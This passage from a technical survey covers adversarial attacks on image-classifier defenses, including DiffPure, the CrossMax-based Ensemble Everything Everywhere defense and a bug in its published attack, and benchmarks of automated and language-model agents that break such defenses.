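where $g$ is the purifier with its noise fixed and $\eta$ is a small random perturbation. At 50 noising steps the rate was 0.299 and accuracy under the known-noise attack was 8.6%. At 100 steps the figures were 0.231 and 23.7%, and at 150 steps 0.201 and 35.3%. A purifier that squeezes nearby images closer together leaves less room for a decision boundary to pass between them. The same relationship held across three ways of running the diffusion model, which makes it more convincing than the older explanation that purification moves the image back toward the clean original. Purified images in fact ended up farther from the original than the adversarial ones had been.

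The long denoising process that made DiffPure so hard to evaluate seems to contribute little to its robustness. Li and colleagues tried a version that adds noise at the start but none while denoising. Cutting the denoising from 100 steps to one barely changed its accuracy under attack (41.21% to 41.41%) and lowered its clean accuracy only from 93.50% to 91.80%. Their own defense retrains the diffusion model to map noised adversarial images back to clean ones. They report a modest average gain of 4.4 points over DiffPure under their exact-gradient attack, which is a much better test than the one that produced the original 71%.

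Even so, purification does worse than adversarial training at this budget. An adversarially trained classifier kept 60.0% accuracy under attack on its own, but at most 51.75% on average over ten runs when Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of it.

Some recent evaluations still replace the purifier with the identity function when computing gradients, including the evaluation of the 2026 audio deepfake detector, which contains a diffusion purifier. On images, this approximation overstated DiffPure's accuracy by more than 40 points. The detector's robustness therefore remains unknown until someone attacks it with gradients computed through the purifier.

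## One recent defense attacked from start to finish, and how far the work can be automated

Ensemble Everything Everywhere is a 2024 defense that adds randomness to the image and uses an unusual rule to combine predictions. Attackers had to combine most of the standard techniques to break it. The first published attack had a serious bug, which one of the defense's designers found.

### How the defense works

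In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) drew on human vision. The eye jitters constantly and sees less detail away from the center of its view, so the brain never has to recognize an object from one fixed picture. They imitated this by giving the classifier four copies of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, all scaled back up to 32. Each copy gets its own random noise, a shift of up to 3 pixels, and small random changes in contrast and color. The noise has a strength of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, about three times the usual attack budget of 8/255.

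The defense also uses the network's inner layers. When an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the features in its middle layers still look mostly like those of a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore attach a small linear classifier to each of many layers and combine the classifiers' predictions.

The usual way to combine them is to average the scores, but then one layer with an extreme score can decide the result. A rule called CrossMax aims to prevent this. Let $Z_{l,c}$ be the score that the classifier on layer $l$ gives to class $c$. CrossMax first subtracts each classifier's highest score, then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class:

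$$Z'_{l,c}=Z_{l,c}-\max_j Z_{l,j},\qquad Z''_{l,c}=Z'_{l,c}-\max_i Z'_{i,c}.$$

The final score for class $c$ is the $k$-th highest of the values $Z''_{l,c}$ across the layers, with $k=3$ in the released code.

Here is an invented example with three inner classifiers and $k=2$. The image shows a dog, and an attack has fooled only classifier C.

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
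| Classifier B | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Classifier C | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Average | 1.3 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| CrossMax | −1 | 0 | −3 |

The average gives "car" because of one extreme score, while CrossMax still gives "dog".

### Why it looked credible

Under AutoAttack, the defense kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar test set with 100 classes. Without any adversarial training, it was comparable to the top three published models on CIFAR-10 and beat the best one on CIFAR-100 by about 5 points. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was over 90%, and each prediction took a single pass through the network.

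The defense also had interpretable gradients. Optimizing a blank image for a class produced a picture with recognizable features of that class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a model whose adversarial examples look meaningful to people will also be robust. The pictures also suggested that gradient attacks could make progress against the defense, but they came from an attack with no limit on how much it could change the image. Gradients that work for large changes may still fail when the perturbation is limited to 8/255.

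One of the paper's own experiments gave reason for caution. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained ten ordinary networks, each easy to fool, and combined them with CrossMax instead of averaging them. At a budget of 6/255, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 17. They tested the combination only with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, which both follow the gradient, so the gain could have come from a masked gradient rather than robustness.

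### The diagnosis

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues released their evaluation in November 2024 as *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. A corrected version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, followed in February 2025.

They first plotted the loss around a test image and found a surface covered in spikes. Freezing the randomness made it much smoother, although one large local minimum remained. Averaging the loss over many runs gave a stable overall shape with small spikes. They also ran the unit test that plants a known adversarial example near each image. The original attack found it only 60% of the time, below the 95% needed to pass.

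Zhang and colleagues interpret the plots as showing that randomness was the main obstacle. The minimum that remained after freezing suggests that CrossMax was also an obstacle, and the attack results support that.

### The attack stage by stage

The larger models behind the 72% figure were not public, so Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with its released code. They attacked 100 test images with a budget of 8/255 and averaged each result over ten runs of the defense.

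| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Transfer from a model that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaging gradients over copies | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more copies and another loss | 11.3 | 14 |

Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack, probably because 500 steps averaged out some of the randomness.

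The transfer stage brought the largest single gain on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, computed adversarial examples against that model, and tested them on the real defense. Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein described a similar attack at about the same time, in a public comment on the defense paper's review page.

Averaging over copies then lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by another 5 points, compared with 20 points against ME-Net. But the 500 steps had already averaged out some of the randomness, so measuring the effect of copies after them understates what copies contribute. In a separate test, the attack kept getting stronger up to about 100 copies. Using 100 copies at each of 500 steps would require 50,000 gradients per image.

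The last stage changed three settings at once, so the table can't show which one mattered most. It is also unclear why 11% and 14% remain. Training on noisy copies may have made the network itself slightly more robust, as training on masked images seems to have done for ME-Net. A stronger attack might also lower both figures to zero. With only 100 images, a different sample could easily shift either figure by 3 points.

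### Why replacing CrossMax outright worked

Athalye and colleagues advised attackers to keep the real step on the forward pass, but replacing CrossMax on both passes worked far better here than differentiating through it. This exception is probably due to where CrossMax sits and what its exact gradient looks like.

Full replacement had done badly against PixelDefend and thermometer encoding, but both come before the classifier, so every later layer received the wrong input. CrossMax comes last, so replacing it leaves the noisy copies, the inner layers and their scores unchanged, and affects only how the attack combines those scores into a loss.

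The exact gradient of CrossMax, meanwhile, can be badly misleading. Suppose the attacker in the invented example wants the label "cat". The final score for cat is classifier A's gap between cat and dog, minus the same gap in classifier B:

$$(1-4)-(3-5)=-1.$$

The gradient therefore points toward raising A's score for cat and lowering B's. If B's score for cat falls from 3 to 2, the final score for cat rises to 0, which only ties with dog. If B's score falls below 2, the classifiers swap roles and the final score for cat falls again. An attack that follows this gradient can get stuck where A and B agree and both still rank dog first. The gradient of the average avoids this problem because it pushes all three classifiers toward cat.

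An attack on the average also has a good chance of transferring. If it makes every inner classifier rank the same wrong class first, that class gets a final CrossMax score of 0, the highest possible, and wins unless another class ties with it. The transfer fails when the attack fools a few layers by a wide margin and leaves the rest unchanged, as with "car" in the example. More steps may help the attack change the other layers too.

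The loss curves are consistent with this account. Examples from the averaging model reached a higher loss on the real defense than examples that PGD had optimized directly against it, which is one of the five warning signs of a masked gradient.

Full replacement is therefore worth trying when the difficult step only combines scores at the end of the network. The comparison was with CrossMax's exact gradient, so it doesn't show whether full replacement would beat BPDA, which would keep CrossMax on the forward pass and use the average only on the backward pass.

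### The budget bug

The first version of the evaluation had two further stages after averaging over copies. It improved the transferred images with a few PGD steps on the real defense, then repeated this for several rounds. The reported accuracy fell to 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains what went wrong. Fort could not reproduce the results with separate code that tracked the size of each perturbation, and then found the cause in the attackers' private repository. In outline, the faulty loop did this:

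```
image = x
repeat up to 20 times:
    image = pgd(image, budget)     # clips to image ± budget, not x ± budget
```

Each round stayed within 8/255 of its starting image, but each new round started from the previous round's output. When Fort reran the code, the largest change from the original image was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. One published example image reached 83/255, more than ten times the budget, and its noise was plainly visible. Twenty rounds could in principle reach 160/255, or 0.63, more than enough to turn any image solid gray.

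The first author agreed with Fort's diagnosis on December 10, 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later. The mistake did not affect the earlier stages, whose figures stayed the same in the corrected version.

The main conclusion still holds after the correction, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 61.8% to 11.3%. Fort maintains that the defense has meaningful robustness, and reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly bounded attack. He used a stronger model with classifiers on 54 layers, so his result doesn't contradict the 14% that Zhang and colleagues measured on a smaller model. Both figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

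Fort also argues that some successful attacks within the budget shouldn't count as failures, because people make the same mistake. At a lecture, Fort showed an attacked picture of a house that the model labeled a road, and one of the sea that it labeled a mountain. Most of the audience, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the model. The objection is reasonable, but two images and a restricted choice are weak evidence, especially when the pictures are blurry and only 32 by 32 pixels. Evaluators could test the claim by asking people to label a random sample of attacked images.

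Attackers' usual precautions can miss a bug like this because the warning signs, the unit test and most of the indicators of attack failure are designed to detect attacks that are too weak. An attack that exceeds the perturbation budget passes them easily, and the attacker has little reason to question a result of 0.3%. A separate scoring script with a budget check would have caught this bug at once. Attackers can also run the same code on an adversarially trained network whose robust accuracy many groups have measured. If accuracy there falls far below the established figure, the cause is more likely to be a bug than a better attack.

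### Searching for an attack automatically

Zhang and colleagues needed no new techniques, and they call breaking a defense mainly a matter of applying known ones rigorously. That raises the question of whether software could do it. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked on all thirteen of their targets.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automated part of this work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. Their tool searches over three things: the attack algorithm and its settings, including how to average over randomness; the loss; and changes to the network that make it easier to attack. To change the network, the tool can delete a layer or use BPDA, where the surrogate is the identity, a small trained layer, or two trained layers with a nonlinear function between them.

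The search begins with a default gradient attack and tries each surrogate and each deletion in every possible place. It keeps the best modified network and tests 64 attacks on 100 images. It discards the worst three quarters of the attacks, doubles the number of images, and repeats until one attack remains. The search selects three attacks this way, choosing each new one using only the images on which the earlier ones failed. The tool computes adversarial examples on the modified network but checks them on the real defense, so deleting a layer is the same tactic as replacing CrossMax.

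Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 models, after adding BPDA to AutoAttack to make the comparison fair. On ten models, the tool lowered accuracy by 3 to 51 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On the rest, it did about equally well, typically in half the time.

The best surrogate varied by defense. On thermometer encoding, a 50-step attack left 18.5% accuracy with the identity as the surrogate, 8.9% with one trained layer and 3.7% with two. On a model that used JPEG compression, the identity was slightly better than either trained surrogate, but it still left 84.0% accuracy. That model also had a layer, called a reverse sigmoid, that distorted the classifier's output scores. The search deleted this layer, and the final attack reduced accuracy to 5.24%.

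The tool's results depended on its time limit. With a few seconds per image, its attacks left one adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network with 63.56% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Raising the limit to 30 seconds reduced accuracy to 17.70% but increased the total running time from under two hours to 38.

The search's results also depended on which techniques it could use. To test it without the most suitable one, Yao and colleagues removed the method that estimates gradients from loss values, which was already known to reduce another k-winners-take-all network to 0.16% accuracy. The search found a different attack that left 2.31%. On five of the best adversarially trained models, it never improved on AutoAttack by more than 0.08 points. Yao and colleagues see this as a limit of their search space, but it would also be expected if those models are about as robust as they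 appear.

This tool would have had trouble with Ensemble Everything Everywhere, because it can delete a layer only if the layer's input and output have the same shape, and CrossMax turns a table of scores into a single row. The search might have removed the two subtractions, but it could not have replaced the final selection with an average. A person would have to add that option, and Yao and colleagues expect experts to keep supplying such ideas.

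### Language-model agents as attackers

A language model can write new code, so it isn't restricted to a fixed list of replacements. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language-model agent can break a defense when given its source code.

To find the defenses, they filtered about 612,000 papers down to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defenses and had public code. Most of that code still didn't run after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 exercises from a Google course on evaluating robustness, each a published defense rewritten in short, clean code.

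The agent gets the defense's code, a working forward pass, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return 1,000 altered images. An attack counts as successful if it cuts the defense's accuracy to less than half its clean value. Because the agent submits images rather than an accuracy figure, the scoring code can check for itself that they stay within the budget.

Simply asking a model for an attack never worked, even with eight attempts per defense. Carlini and colleagues therefore divided the job into four stages, and counted how many of the 51 real defenses Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each one:

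1. Run the defense on an image in a standard format: 31.
2. Make it differentiable: 22.
3. Carry out a useful single-step attack: 13.
4. Extend this to a full iterative attack: 11.

Many failures came from ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. On some randomized defenses, the agent failed at the first stage because it rejected a correct version whose outputs didn't match exactly from run to run.

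Other attacks failed because of bad gradients. In one case the agent wrapped a non-differentiable operation in a custom function whose gradient was the sum of the input pixels. When a gradient existed but didn't help the attack, the agent never found the cause. On Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the best attempt lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7%, a much smaller drop than AutoAttack achieved without any adaptation. Agents did better on some other well-known targets, and one reduced the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network from 85.0% to 2.0%.

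The conference version of the benchmark, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), added stronger agents.

| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses, so success on clean teaching code is a poor predictor of success on research code.

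At least six of the 51 real defenses are variants of adversarial training. These typically keep more than half of their clean accuracy under every known attack, so no agent can be expected to break them by the benchmark's definition. They explain only a small part of the gap, though, because leaving them out would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 22% to 24%.

Some of the defenses also have published attacks that a model may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this inflated the scores, because giving the agent the relevant attack paper didn't noticeably improve its results.

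The original agent was cheap to run. It took between one and two and a half days to work through all 75 defenses on a single graphics card and cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. The conference scores date from July 2025, and language models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so current agents could probably break more than 37%.
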